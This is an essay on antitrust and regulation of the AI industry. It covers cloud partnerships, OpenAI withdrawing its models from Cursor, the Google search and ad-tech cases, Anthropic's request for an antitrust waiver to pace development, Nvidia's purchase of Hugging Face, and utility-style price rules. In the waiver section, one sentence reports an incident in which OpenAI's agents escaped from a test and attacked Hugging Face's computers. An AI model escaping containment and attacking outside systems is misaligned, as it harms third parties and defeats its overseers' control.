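The report has evidence about lock-in in AI that the 2024 article lacked. Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that has adapted its software to those chips must also change chips if it leaves the cloud. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, and a note in its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. The note is only one piece of evidence, and it doesn't show how much the move cost. Anthropic's deals with both Amazon and Google show that a developer can sometimes use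 two clouds.

Staff also described a newer way of absorbing a start-up without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft made a deal with the AI company Inflection, Amazon with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. The larger companies reportedly hired leading employees and paid to license the technology. Each start-up's chief executive took a senior post at the larger company. These deals fit the article's warning about acquisitions better than any example it gave, although they do not prove that the start-ups would have become strong competitors.

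The evidence is ambiguous on whether the partnerships deprived other companies of computing. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. According to another document, steep discounts let a few large customers take a disproportionate share of scarce chips. Start-ups evidently went without chips, but almost everyone was short of them, and staff did not find that a cloud company had withheld chips to protect its partner.

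The FTC staff had documents from only five companies, offered no formal legal or economic analysis and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. They called the possible effects on competition "areas to watch". Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, was more forceful in the FTC press release, saying the report shed light on how such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, agreed only in part, in Ferguson's (2025) *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Britain's competition authority had by then closed its own inquiries into the Amazon and Google partnerships with Anthropic. The study therefore supports Narechania and Sitaraman's account of how cloud companies could harm competitors, but leaves open whether they have done so.

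### OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026 OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor, an application that competed with its own coding product, Codex. Cursor, made by the start-up Anysphere, lets programmers choose among AI models to write and edit code. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had merged with his AI company xAI in February, announced in June that it would buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with those of Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together. The sale closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*.

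Two weeks later OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would wind down the contract, and proposed to end access on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that OpenAI gave the example of X, formerly Twitter, which had allegedly breached a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the social network. OpenAI added that it usually relies on custom contracts with partners as large as SpaceX to make sure that they follow its terms and use its models safely. Its agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership.

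OpenAI called the decision "incredibly tough" and gave the longest notice the contract provided for. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Programmers can still use supported models in Cursor through their own API keys, the codes that identify a customer to OpenAI, according to the research firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). But Cursor can no longer offer the models as part of its own service, and it loses its contractual access to future ones. IDC regards the decision as a competitive move that strengthens Codex.

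OpenAI's decision closely resembles the extreme case that Narechania and Sitaraman described, in which the owner of a model shuts out an application that competes with its own. It is also a refusal to supply a rival, which is a common form of discrimination by vertically integrated companies. Why OpenAI refused and how much harm the refusal does are harder questions.

The timing somewhat supports OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI supplied Cursor before the sale, when it was already a coding tool, so the new owner seems to have made the difference. But the sale also gave OpenAI a contractual right to cancel, which it may not have had earlier, and made Cursor part of a company that trains competing models. OpenAI could equally have been protecting Codex. The exception for programmers with their own keys slightly supports OpenAI's explanation, since a company determined to keep its models out of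 Cursor would presumably have tried to close that route too. OpenAI's treatment of other coding tools that compete with Codex and have no connection with Musk would be better evidence. If it keeps supplying them on the same terms, distrust of SpaceX is the more likely reason.

SpaceX also differs from the developers Narechania and Sitaraman were mainly worried about, who depend on a model's owner and have no alternative. It was worth $2.64 trillion in June, according to Fortune, and has its own models to put into Cursor. The case shows that OpenAI could withdraw its models from a leading application on eleven weeks' notice, but not that it has enough market power to ruin a competitor by doing so. The sale price is also evidence against the kill zone, since a start-up that relied on its competitors' models was still worth $60 billion to a buyer.

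An independent start-up could be much more vulnerable to the same decision. IDC expects the dispute to push companies to integrate models and coding tools more closely. If each large developer supplied its models mainly to its own tool, programmers would find it harder to compare models in one place, and a new company might have to train a model before it could sell a coding tool.

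## Why they prefer rules in advance to antitrust cases

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to write rules for the AI stack now, because they expect antitrust cases to come too late and achieve too little. Lawyers call such rules ex ante because they apply to a whole sector before anything goes wrong, whereas antitrust cases are ex post because they concern past conduct. The argument for acting early depends on whether the AI industry is stable enough to regulate and whether antitrust is as weak as they claim.

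### Regulating a fast-moving technology

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the structure of the AI industry doesn't change as quickly as the technology. This is their reply to the common objection that AI changes too quickly for regulators to keep up, which scholars call the pacing problem. A new model may be much better than the last one, but its developer still needs huge numbers of chips and depends on the few companies that supply them. The harms Narechania and Sitaraman expect come from that dependence. For instance, a rule that made a cloud provider charge all developers the same price wouldn't need rewriting whenever one of them released a new model.

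Where a question remains open, as with companies that both make chips and run cloud services, they would choose rules that don't depend on the answer. A government can require such companies to treat customers equally or open their systems to those of competitors without breaking the companies up.

They also argue that waiting has drawbacks, and cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough about it to regulate it well. By the time people understand it, the industry has enough political power to delay, weaken or block regulation. They also quote with approval Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who makes the related point that if government holds back, companies write the standards themselves to suit their own interests.

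Collingridge's dilemma also gives a reason to wait, however, because early regulators know too little. The main reply is that the industry's structure is stable. That is more convincing for chips and cloud computing, where a competitor needs years and billions of dollars to build a factory or a network of data centres, than for models, where several companies have caught up with OpenAI since 2023.

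### How the courts narrowed antitrust law

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that companies often won't face legal consequences even after they cause harm, because the Supreme Court has made several of the most relevant antitrust claims hard to win. They are replying to some opponents of regulation who favour "permissionless innovation", in which companies need no advance approval and face legal action only after they cause harm.

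Predatory pricing is one example. Suppose a cloud company loses $50 million by undercutting a new competitor until the competitor closes. Since 1993, the competitor has had to prove both that the prices were below cost and that the company was likely to recover the $50 million later by charging more. The Supreme Court has doubted that companies often try this, and it is cautious because low prices are usually what competition is meant to produce. Narechania and Sitaraman think companies may well try it in AI, because switching cloud providers or models is expensive, so the winner could raise its prices without losing many customers. By the time a plaintiff can point to the higher prices, the competitor may be gone.

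In a price squeeze, a company charges competitors a high price for something they need while selling its own finished product cheaply. Internet providers that relied on AT&T's lines accused it of doing this in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2009. At a hypothetical wholesale price of $30 a month and a retail price of $29, no competitor could have made money, however efficient it was. The Court ruled that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to its competitors in the first place, so they could not demand a fairer price. The owner of a foundation model could squeeze application developers in the same way, by charging a lot for its API and little for its own application.

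The older essential-facilities doctrine might have helped. It requires a monopolist to share something its competitors cannot reasonably duplicate, if sharing is feasible and it has refused them access. Narechania and Sitaraman think cloud infrastructure, data and foundation models could qualify. But leading antitrust scholars dislike the doctrine, and in 2004 the Court declined to adopt or reject it, warning that forced sharing might discourage companies from building such facilities. A company in Cursor's position would therefore find it hard to win a lawsuit. It would have to prove that OpenAI has monopoly power, and then persuade a court that a monopolist must supply its rival.

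### Courts and agencies

Antitrust has other drawbacks even where the law is favourable. The government must sue each company separately, and it has limited staff and money. Private companies can sue too, but Narechania and Sitaraman expect many to hold back, because an application developer may depend on the model of the company it would be suing. Meanwhile, the market may consolidate in ways that no court can later undo.

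They also think agencies are better suited than courts to regulating AI. Judges know little about new technologies, and their rulings become precedents that are hard to revise. An agency can employ specialists, gather evidence from many sources and write different rules for different situations. It also has to hear from the public and respond to elections, which they see as a democratic advantage.

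Rules can be unstable, though, when agencies respond to elections. The Federal Communications Commission, which Narechania once advised on network neutrality, adopted strong neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Because companies can challenge an agency's rules in court, making rules in advance does not avoid judges altogether.

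Narechania and Sitaraman would keep antitrust for specific abuses and for policing markets in general. They accept Tim Wu's argument that the biggest cases shape markets by deterring other companies. But they claim antitrust will not be enough by itself in an industry that tends towards concentration.

### Bias and privacy

Antitrust cases rarely deal with biased or intrusive software, but Narechania and Sitaraman think attention to market structure could help with both. Regulators can use it to decide which layer to regulate. If poor training data make a model biased, rules for the companies that store and process data may work better than rules for every application built on the model. To keep AI away from criminals, a government could make cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do, which would push them to screen customers. It could also license everyone who uses those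 layers. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that such duties might make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

Competition might also improve AI applications. In one of their hypothetical examples, a company controls the market for cancer-diagnosis software because it alone has the necessary data. It can charge high prices and spend little on accuracy because hospitals have no alternative. A competitor with its own data would give the company a reason to make its software more accurate. They also cite an unpublished paper by Yifei Wang that found a causal link between competition and privacy.

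Another example is less convincing. They imagine police using a biased facial-recognition program because its owner has shut out every competitor. But the people it misidentifies have no say in which program the police use, so more competition would help them only if the police cared enough about the errors to buy a better one.

### The Google cases as a test

In two cases against Google, over internet search and advertising technology, the Justice Department proved that the company had broken the law. The cases are a good test of the complaint that antitrust is slow because they show how long the process takes even when it succeeds.

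| Case | Filed | Court found Google liable | Court chose remedies | Time from filing to remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
| Advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025 | September 2026 | 3 years 7 months |

Both cases continued after the courts chose remedies. In the search case, both sides appealed, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that the remedies were still not ready in late October 2026, six years after the government sued. In the advertising case, Google and the Justice Department filed competing drafts of the final order that month, according to AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments*. The order will take effect 60 days after the judge signs it, and Google plans to appeal.

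In the search case, Google had paid large sums to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta restricted exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but he let it keep its browser, Chrome. The Justice Department had at first also wanted Google to sell its holdings in AI companies, but it dropped that demand in March 2025, before Mehta ruled on it.

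Judge Mehta's ruling gave a lot of weight to Google's argument that generative AI had transformed the market, according to Digiday. He treated rapid technical change as a reason for restraint, which is awkward for Narechania and Sitaraman, who think governments can regulate despite it. He may have been right if AI companies can take customers from Google. But the long wait for a ruling also helped Google, because the competition it pointed to hardly existed when the government sued in 2020.

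The advertising case is closer to the problem they describe in AI, because it concerned vertical integration. Google owned both AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for space on websites, and the main program that websites use to manage that space, which had 91 per cent of its market. PPC Land's *judge spares googles ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) describes how Google favoured its own exchange. Under one practice, called "first look", AdX could buy a space before other exchanges could bid. A competitor's lawsuit dates this practice to 2010, more than a decade before the government sued.

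The government wanted Google to sell AdX, but Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to order the sale. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that she followed an appeals court's ruling in the Microsoft case, which requires a "significant causal connection" between illegal conduct and a monopoly before a judge breaks up a company. Google's monopoly also had lawful causes, such as the demand it brought from its own advertisers. According to PPC Land, Brinkema also saw no obvious buyer, expected appeals to delay a sale for years, and thought the market might look quite different by the time a sale was complete.

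She instead ordered Google to change its conduct. AdX must offer its bids to competing programs on the same terms as to Google's own. Websites will be able to take their data with them if they switch, and Google may not make them use AdX to use its other program. A monitor with access to Google's source code will check compliance for six years. These duties closely resemble the nondiscrimination and interoperability rules that Narechania and Sitaraman recommend for AI, but they apply to only one company and come long after the conduct began.

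The Justice Department warned in a brief that conduct remedies would turn the court and the plaintiffs into ["ad tech bureaucrats"], forever supervising a company with every incentive to resist. This is a good argument for a specialised agency, since someone has to do the supervising and a court isn't equipped for it. But the same concern applies to the advance rules that Narechania and Sitaraman propose, many of which would need the same kind of supervision across several companies at once.

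Opinions differ on how much the order will achieve. The Department of Justice (2026) called it "substantial relief". According to the National Law Review, an expert for the government estimated that ending one of Google's pricing rules would by itself cut AdX's fee from 20 per cent to about 16.6 per cent. Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the two rulings together change very little about Google's monopolies. AdExchanger's *The Google Antitrust Remedies Are Too Little, Too Late* reports that some publishers think the remedies come a decade late. The order covers display advertising on the open web, but much advertising has since moved to video and shopping sites, and AI search is reducing the traffic that websites can sell. Google had also abandoned first look before the court banned it.

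The cases bear out the complaint about delay. They give less support to the complaint that the courts have narrowed the law, since the government won on liability, although the strict test for a break-up limited what it could obtain. They also show that companies will sometimes sue a firm they depend on. Two advertising companies, Index Exchange and Teads, have sued Google for damages, though only after the government had won its ruling on liability. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that Brinkema counted private lawsuits as a further incentive for Google to comply.

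The cases don't prove that advance rules would have worked faster. Congress could have regulated online advertising at any time since 2010 but never did. A fair comparison has to include the years it takes to pass a law, write detailed rules and defend them in court.

### The case for relying on enforcement

Andrew Ferguson, who partly dissented from the FTC's study of the cloud partnerships, now chairs the agency and is much less worried about AI models. In August 2026 he called competition among their developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). When asked whether four or five large developers were enough, he would not name a number but said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling.

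Ferguson saw risks in chips, energy and construction. A company with a monopoly in one of these could squeeze AI developers, or a company could acquire control of something they all need. This is close to what Narechania and Sitaraman say about the lower layers of the stack, but they disagree with Ferguson mainly about timing. Ferguson would act when a monopolist breaks the law or a company proposes a harmful merger. Narechania and Sitaraman would impose duties on suppliers beforehand, partly because a supplier can charge high prices or refuse to deal with a rival without breaking antitrust law.

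Regulation can also fail, for example through capture, where regulated companies gain enough influence over the rules to make them protective. Narechania and Sitaraman fear that AI companies will use their political power to block regulation, but companies with that much power could also shape it. A large developer might welcome a costly licensing system, for example, because it could afford the lawyers and a start-up couldn't. Rules that make a dominant company serve its competitors are harder for that company to turn to its advantage, though it could still lobby for exceptions and weak enforcement.

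Rules can also outlive their purpose. Until Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, and this protected established airlines from newcomers. But deregulation has had mixed results for competition. Four airlines now control about 75 per cent of American domestic markets, according to *Clearing the Runway for Unfettered Competition in the Airline Industry*, a speech by a Justice Department official (Kallay 2025). Lax antitrust enforcement may have contributed to this concentration, since the largest airlines grew partly by buying competitors. An expiry date, or a rule like Narechania's for broadband that lapses when a competitor arrives, would reduce the risk of keeping a rule too long.

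### The request for an antitrust exemption

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He argued that AI was speeding up AI development and that safety research wasn't keeping pace. He also pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours.

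Each developer may slow down by itself, but if competitors agree to slow down, courts could treat the agreement as a restriction on output or innovation, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. Safety is an uncertain defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding among engineers was lawful because it protected public safety.

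Some cooperation is easier to defend. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that this could be a model for AI companies that want to warn one another about dangerous flaws. But agreeing with a competitor to delay a release is very different from telling it about a flaw, and the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may do that.

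Ferguson responded within days that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He called this "moat-digging", arguing that regulation would keep newcomers out and the exemption would then let the existing companies cooperate. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, but Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing antitrust at the Justice Department, also thought existing law could accommodate work on safety. Woodward offered to meet any developer with a concern, and the department considered issuing guidance.

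Opposition to the exemption crossed party lines. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the two antitrust agencies under President Biden, also saw no need for one. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company did not need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

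Part of the disagreement was about what the companies wanted. Amodei had described a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, but by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A broad exemption would be harder to justify, because companies that agree to release models less often could also compete less on price.

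The companies do face a legal risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the executives' public statements, and the consumers will have to prove that those statements reflect an agreement. Guidance from the Justice Department might persuade a judge in such a case, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from suing, because it only covers what the department itself will do.

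A government could instead require every developer to meet the same safety conditions before releasing a powerful model. Developers would then slow down to obey the law, without needing an agreement among themselves. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, though several wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert preferred regulating AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to make their models safe.

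## Structural separation, equal access, interoperability and price rules for AI

Narechania and Sitaraman take most of their proposed rules for AI from the law of networks, platforms and utilities (NPU law), which developed around railways, telephones and power. A government could bar a company from owning businesses in two layers of the AI stack, require it to treat competitors no worse than its own divisions, require it to make its systems work with theirs, or control its prices. The rules differ a good deal in how much a regulator needs to know about the industry and in how they might affect innovation.

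### Separating the cloud from models and applications

Structural separation limits the kinds of business a company may own. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railways from carrying goods in which they had a stake, except timber. A railway that couldn't carry coal from its own mine had no reason to overcharge competing mines.

Narechania and Sitaraman would use separation in AI mainly to keep cloud computing apart from models and applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity, and would have no AI products of their own to favor with better service. Narechania and Sitaraman also expect that cloud companies would work harder on the cloud itself if they could not profit from models and applications.

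They think separation is easier to enforce than most rules, because a regulator only has to check whether a company owns a forbidden business, not how it treats each customer. That is true once someone has defined the forbidden business, but disputes over the definition can last years. In 1909 the Supreme Court read the Hepburn Act so narrowly that a railway could still carry coal if it sold the coal before carrying it, or if the coal belonged to a genuinely separate company in which the railway held shares. Government lawyers spent another decade arguing over which mining companies were genuinely separate.

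The telephone industry had similar trouble. In 1982 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. The settlement barred those companies from selling long-distance service, providing information services or manufacturing equipment. They repeatedly asked the court for waivers, and a judge lifted the ban on information services in 1991. In 1996 Congress allowed the companies to sell long-distance service once they opened their local networks to competitors.

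A regulator of AI would first have to define cloud computing. Google uses its data centres for its own search engine and also rents capacity to other companies. A separation rule could require Google to sell off only the rental business, or it could bar Google from running its own models in its own data centres, which would be far more disruptive. Cloud companies also sell databases and speech recognition, and it isn't obvious whether those should count as cloud computing.

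Partial ownership is a harder problem, as it was for the railways. If a separation rule covered only businesses that a cloud company controls, Microsoft could keep its stake in OpenAI and would still have a reason to favour it. A rule covering any stake would have blocked the investments by cloud companies that paid for much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing. Both developers might have raised money elsewhere, but probably less of it, or later.

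Separation alone would not stop a cloud company with no AI products of its own from giving one developer a large discount and refusing to serve another. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore combine separation with duties of equal treatment where a company is dominant.

### Equal access and equal prices

Nondiscrimination rules let a company own businesses in several layers as long as it treats other companies' products like its own. Railways and telephone companies had to file their prices with a regulator, publish them and charge every customer the published price. They also had to serve nearly everyone who asked. The pricing and service duties depend on each other, because a company that must serve a competitor but can set any price can set one the competitor can't afford.

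Narechania and Sitaraman would consider equal-access duties throughout the lower layers of the AI stack. Chip designers and manufacturers might have to serve customers equally, at least while chips are scarce. Cloud companies might have to serve any customer at uniform, public prices. Companies that sell stored data might have to sell it to any model developer, and owners of foundation models might have to offer their APIs to application developers on equal terms.

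A regulator would first have to decide which customers are alike. Suppose one developer rents 100,000 chips for three years and another rents ten for an afternoon. The first is cheaper to serve per chip, so a lower price may be fair. But if only two or three companies in the world can place the larger order, a volume discount becomes a price that only the cloud company's partners can get. Utility regulators usually allow discounts that reflect real cost savings, but they need the company's cost records to check them.

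Equal treatment is also hard to define in a shortage. If customers order 200,000 chips and only 100,000 exist, a manufacturer could give everyone half their order, but customers who expected this would order twice what they needed. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, reports that Nvidia has acknowledged instead allocating chips to the customers it thinks will use them soonest. This seemingly neutral rule keeps chips from sitting in warehouses, but it also favours companies that already have finished data centres, which tend to be the largest ones.

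Even identical prices may not protect a competitor from a price squeeze. Suppose an hour of computing costs a cloud company $1 to provide, and it charges everyone $3, including its own AI division. Each unit of an application requires one hour of computing and $1 of other expenses, so an independent developer spends $4 per unit. The cloud company's own application also costs $4 on paper, but its actual cost is $2, because the $2 markup on computing stays within the company. If both sell at $3.50, the cloud company makes $1.50 per unit while the independent developer loses 50 cents.

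By doing this, the cloud company would make $1.50 from the application instead of the $2 it would make from the computing if it left the sale to the independent developer. But it might accept the lower profit for a while if it expected the developer to close. Regulators have sometimes dealt with this in telephone markets by requiring the company's retail price to cover the wholesale price it charges competitors, plus its other costs. Under that rule, the cloud company in the example could not sell its application for less than $4.

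Narechania and Sitaraman concede that equal-treatment rules may be only a second-best answer to self-preferencing, because a regulator must audit the company or rely on complaints that dependent developers may be afraid to make. But such rules would let the cloud companies keep their AI businesses, along with any savings from running cloud and AI together.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says the site has more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models. Narechania and Sitaraman call such a site a model hub and place it in the model layer of the stack. The purchase would give Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, a business in the layer where developers choose models, and often the chips to run them on.

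Their main separation rule probably wouldn't stop Nvidia from buying Hugging Face, because it keeps cloud companies out of models and applications, and Nvidia mostly designs chips. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the deal would return Nvidia to cloud computing, which it had reportedly scaled back about a year earlier. Hugging Face also sells hosting services that run on Nvidia's chips. If the rule covered every company with any cloud business, it would bar the purchase, but it would also require Hugging Face to separate its hosting from its model hub even if nobody bought it. A rule limited to large cloud companies would avoid that result and would probably allow the purchase.

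A broader version of the rule would clearly bar the deal. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that regulators who think chips and cloud computing work best together could let a company own both but nothing in the layers above them. Nvidia could not then own any part of the model layer. It has already released more than 500 models on Hugging Face and invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless the rule made exceptions, Nvidia would have to stop releasing models and sell its stakes. Developers would lose a major supplier of free models, some of which compete with closed models.

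Hugging Face might also lose something, since an analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) thought it probably needed a richer owner to grow. That need is a weak reason to prefer Nvidia over a buyer with no stake in chips, particularly as Hugging Face has said it is close to profitable, according to Fortune (2026).

Nondiscrimination duties would let Nvidia complete the purchase but would restrict how it ran the site. Nvidia would have to accept models designed for any company's chips and could not put its own models first in search results. It would have to give other chipmakers the same technical information it gave its own engineers, at the same time. A strict version would also keep Nvidia's sales staff from seeing what individual customers of its competitors were downloading, since a hub's owner can learn a lot about demand from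 the hub's records.

Nvidia has promised some of this. It says that developers will not have to use its chips and that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' hardware. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the site is to stay independent and not prioritize Nvidia's hardware. These promises are close to what a regulator might order, but Nvidia could drop them later, and competitors would have no regulator to complain to.

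Performance would be the hardest thing to monitor. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), commenters on the deal pointed out that Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its own chips. Suppose a popular new model runs well on Nvidia's chips on the first day and on those of its competitor AMD only six weeks later. Nvidia may have held back information, or AMD may have assigned too few engineers, and a regulator could not tell which from the speed alone. The regulator would do better to check whether both companies received the model and its documentation on the same day.

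Such a rule matters more the harder Hugging Face is to replace. Its files are easy to copy. A developer can put an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters others can download and run, on several sites if the licence allows, whereas a mine served by one railway had no alternative. But developers go where the models are, and much of their software fetches models from Hugging Face automatically, so a new site would struggle to attract them even if it offered the same files.

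For now, only merger and antitrust law applies. The Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials have also asked whether Nvidia offered customers more AI chips if they bought its networking equipment and another type of processor. A nondiscrimination rule for scarce chips would forbid that practice directly. The department has been examining Nvidia since the Biden administration and may never bring a case. As of early December, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved.

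### Interoperability and the EU Data Act

Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to leave. American telephone companies have to connect calls to one another's networks, so a new company's customers can reach everyone from the first day. The companies must also let customers keep their numbers when they switch. Before that rule, customers who found a cheaper company had to give all their contacts a new number, and many stayed to avoid the trouble.

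Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the same idea to cloud computing, so that a developer could more easily train a model on one company's cloud and run it on another's. They also suggest a common API for models, so that an application built on OpenAI's model could send its requests to Google's instead. Several other model developers already accept requests in OpenAI's format because it helps them win OpenAI's customers. Switching would still take work, because two models can give different answers to the same request. An application's developer would have to test it again and often rewrite its instructions.

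The European Union already has rules of this kind for the cloud. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets a customer begin moving to another provider with at most two months' notice. The old provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. It must then keep the customer's data available for at least 30 days. Since January 2024 providers have been allowed to charge no more than a switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing, even for moving data out.

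The technical duties vary with the service. A company that rents out basic computing must take reasonable steps to help a customer who switches get comparable results from the new provider, but it doesn't have to rebuild the customer's system there. Providers of more complex services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. Some exceptions apply to services built for one customer. Providers can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

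Google, Amazon and Microsoft all dropped their data charges for departing customers worldwide in early 2024, soon after the Act became law and years before the full ban. This supports the case for setting rules in advance, since nobody had to win a lawsuit first, although British regulators were also investigating cloud services at the time. The charges may also have been worth little to the companies.

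Data transfer fees are usually a small part of the cost of leaving a cloud provider. Suppose a company must pay 5 cents a gigabyte to move a million gigabytes of data, or $50,000. If it must also spend $1 million on engineers to rewrite its software, removing the fee reduces its costs by less than 5 per cent. The Data Act also doesn't require Amazon or Google to sell their own AI chips to competing clouds, so developers that depend on those chips would still find it hard to leave. A stronger rule would need technical standards for AI chips and software, and regulators would have to revise them as the chips changed.

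In their most ambitious interoperability proposal, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that policymakers could require competitors to use federated learning, a method of training one model on data that several companies keep separately. Each company receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own customers' data, and sends back the changes to the model's parameters but not the data. A central computer combines these changes and sends out an improved model, and the process repeats.

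This would weaken the data-network effect, because a company with few customers would benefit from what the others had learned. It also protects privacy better than handing over customers' records, although the parameter changes can sometimes reveal the data behind them. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that personal data would be a problem, and suggest also requiring companies to share tools for filtering it out.

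The proposal would be difficult to run fairly. If a company with 100 million users and a start-up with 10,000 receive the same model, the larger company supplies nearly all the data and gains almost nothing, so it might spend less on collecting good data. A regulator would have to decide who may join, who pays for the computing and how to detect companies that contribute bad data. The companies would also sell versions of one model, so customers would have less variety, and a flaw in that model would affect every version.

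### How a regulator would set a price

Rate regulation is the most intrusive of these rules because a public commission decides what a company may charge. A common method begins with the total revenue that the company needs:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (rate of return × capital)

Operating cost includes electricity and wages. Depreciation spreads the cost of long-lived equipment over its useful life. The last term is the return to investors on the money they have in the business. The commission divides the total by expected sales to get a price.

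To apply this to AI, consider a model developer with invented costs. It spends $5 billion a year on operations and has $10 billion of capital in the form of chips and trained models. The commission allows a 10 per cent return, and customers use 2 quadrillion tokens a year. A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than an English word. The price depends heavily on how quickly the company writes off its capital:

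| First-year cost | Capital written off over five years | Capital written off over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Depreciation | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Return on capital | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Allowed revenue | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $4 | $8 |

The company and its spending are the same in both columns. The price doubles only because the commission assumed the company's capital would be useful for one year instead of five. A commission can estimate the useful life of a power line from how long earlier ones lasted. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models, which can become outdated within months.

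Chips and models probably also need different depreciation periods, since a company can use the same chips to run its next model. If $6 billion of the capital were chips that lasted five years and $4 billion were training that lasted one, depreciation would be $5.2 billion and the price $5.60. The company would have a reason to label as much spending as it could as training, because that would raise its price immediately.

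Misjudging how long a model will remain valuable would be expensive. Suppose the commission sets a five-year recovery period, but a competitor makes the model worthless after two. The company has recovered $4 billion of its capital and has $6 billion still to recover. If the commission adds this to the price of the next model, new customers pay for a product they never used. If it doesn't, investors lose the money and will probably demand a higher return in future.

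A guaranteed return can also encourage waste. If investors would accept 8 per cent and the commission allows 10, every extra $1 billion of chips earns them $20 million a year more than they needed, whether or not customers benefit. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect, after the two who described it in 1962. A commission can refuse to count unnecessary equipment, but it would then have to judge how many chips a developer needs.

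AI prices have also changed faster than most commissions act. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model in 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. A commission that spent a year calculating a fair price for o3 would have finished after most customers had stopped using it. If the commission had also made that price a minimum, as some transport regulators once did, it could have kept customers from getting the lower price.

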